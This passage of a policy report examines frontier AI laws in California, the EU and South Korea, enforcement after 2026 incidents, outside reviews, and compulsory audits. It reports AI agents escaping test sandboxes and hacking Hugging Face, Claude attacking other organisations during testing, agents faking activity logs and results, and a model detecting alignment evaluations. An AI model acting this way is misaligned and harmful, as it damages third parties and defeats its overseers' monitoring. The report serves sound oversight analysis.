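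The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who happened to notice that colleagues had skipped a promised test might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

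These employees matter because the state has few other ways to discover a breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

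New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What the EU rules add

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These rules have applied since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, according to the European Commission.

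The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires more than SB 53 does. A signatory's framework must be "state-of-the-art", divide each risk into tiers, and specify the mitigations each tier would require. The company must also explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. Karnofsky had wanted if-then commitments to encourage this kind of planning, but most companies had never published such a forecast.

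The company must have its framework ready at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Before release, it also sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The law firm BCLP says this report covers how the company identified and analysed the risks. Under the Code, independent outside evaluators are also expected to test the model. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

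Under these requirements, the AI Office can check whether a company follows its framework and question whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The Report raises doubts about both. The company still proposes its own limits on acceptable risk, so the AI Office needs the expertise to challenge those limits.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations and require mitigations. It can also restrict a model's availability or make the company withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

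The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions in which the AI Office tries to resolve problems with a company. These may fix weak practices quickly, but outsiders cannot see what the AI Office found or what the company agreed to change.

The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit.

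South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the government. It relies less on a company's own published framework. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The Act could eventually produce evidence on adherence and effectiveness, but it has had little time to do so.

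### What stays confidential

Under both SB 53 and the Code, regulators receive more than the public does.

| Information | What the public gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | The text, possibly with redactions | The same text |
| SB 53 assessment of a newly released model | A summary of the assessment and results | The same summary |
| SB 53 assessment of risks from internal use | No required disclosure | A summary, normally every three months |
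| SB 53 critical safety incident | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | A report within 15 days |
| SB 53 whistleblower report | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | The report, if the employee contacts the state |
| EU framework and Model Report | A summary, where it helps to assess or reduce risk | The documents |

California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later recover the missing passages. The public, however, may not be able to tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a failed test.

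A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends this division. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own practices because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. The resulting evidence could help ease the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. Two of the Carnegie report's writers, Stephen Clare and Scott Singer, also worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. *Trust but Verify* still concludes that California needs better capacity for evaluation and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

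### Enforcement after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three other organisations during testing.

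SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But an official from that office told lawmakers on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except during an evaluation designed to bring out that deception.

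The fourth kind is somewhat open to dispute. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. But California would also have needed to find that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, so its decision was defensible.

The decision exposes a weakness in the law. SB 53 requires reports mainly after serious harm, so it leaves out most near misses, which could help the state judge effectiveness. Voluntary disclosure does not reliably fill this gap. Mission Local notes that agents hijacked a German website in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident when Reuters later linked the company to it.

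At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, which had taken effect seven months earlier. Her statement is not evidence that companies were breaking the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the state sued the company. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were, and that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. CalMatters' *California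 is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) also reports that Bonta blames a lack of safeguards.

The first allegation resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but California's general consumer protection laws also forbid misleading the public. The lawsuit therefore does not clearly show that the state is enforcing SB 53. It may still reveal more than the routine disclosures SB 53 requires, because a court case can force a company to produce internal documents.

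Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient.

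Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and OpenAI describes the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face hack as an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. This description makes the exemption harder for the Commission to overcome.

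The opposing argument is that a company must assess and reduce risks before it puts a model on the market, and that the incidents could show it failed to do so during internal research. The Code supports this view, since its signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development. But the Code only offers a way to comply with the Act and cannot extend what the Act covers. If the exemption applies, regulators could have little power over a company's most capable systems until it decides to sell them.

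### What outside reviewers could examine

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI invited METR, an outside evaluator, to examine some of their internal systems. METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. It assessed each company as a whole, which suits risks that arise before any release. It did not audit whether the companies had kept every promise in their frameworks.

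METR's review of the Hugging Face incident was narrower. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, mostly between 7 and 13 July. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy (METR, 2026).

The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. It also left out earlier incidents during training, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the reviewers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Readers could therefore learn a good deal about the agents from the review, but very little about whether OpenAI's managers had followed their own procedures.

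The reviewers had considerable freedom to publish. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is better than a confidential report because readers can tell when a redaction matters. Limits on what the reviewers could investigate restricted the results more than the redactions did.

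OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings and suggest improvements. CrowdStrike has more experience investigating break-ins than an AI research group does, but it was working for OpenAI, and OpenAI described CrowdStrike's role in its own technical report.

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, which has no regulations to enforce. Companies give it access to models voluntarily. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Even a publicly funded reviewer with early access may therefore struggle to learn how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

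METR now wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It has documented 44 cases in which agents broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so they could look for the cause of a failure more fully than the six-day review could.

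### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

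Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the company's investigation. Both could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to control how staff share sensitive information, but firing people over their contact with an evaluator can still make others more cautious about helping evaluators.

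The dispute also points to a limit in SB 53. Its whistleblower provisions protect disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators such as METR. An employee who wants that protection has to contact the government or raise the problem internally, even if an evaluator would understand it better.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

California twice came close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required leading developers to have a third party audit their safety practices every year. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final version of SB 53 did not include the audit requirement.

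A serious objection to outside audits is that the field is immature. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against established standards, but there is no agreed standard for how strong a safeguard against misuse must be. An auditor might certify that a company had followed its framework even if the framework does little to reduce risk, which could give the public false confidence.

Outside reviews also create a security risk, because an auditor with access to model weights, training data or the details of biological tests could leak them or become a target for thieves. Working on a company's premises, as the METR reviewers did, reduces this risk because the most sensitive material can stay there.

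Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A hypothetical $5 million annual audit would cost about 1% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Delays could do more harm, since an audit that held up a release for a month might let a competitor get ahead. Auditors could avoid much of this delay by checking a company's procedures throughout the year instead of just before each release.

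The main argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones are limited. OpenAI decided who could investigate the Hugging Face incident, for how long and on which questions. A reviewer who needs a company's permission also has a reason not to upset it, even if the company isn't paying them. If the law guaranteed reviewers access and set the scope of the review, a company could not exclude its own decisions from it.

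Auditing whether a company follows its safety framework is much easier than auditing whether the framework works. An auditor can already check whether the company ran the tests it promised and who approved the release, even without agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The immaturity of standards is therefore a good reason to delay certifying that a model is safe, but not to delay checking whether companies keep their promises.

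After the incidents, California Attorney General Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). On 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on a proposal to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Permanent auditors could see problems develop before a company decided to disclose them. They would need strict security rules, protection from dismissal by the company they audit, and a clear list of what to check.
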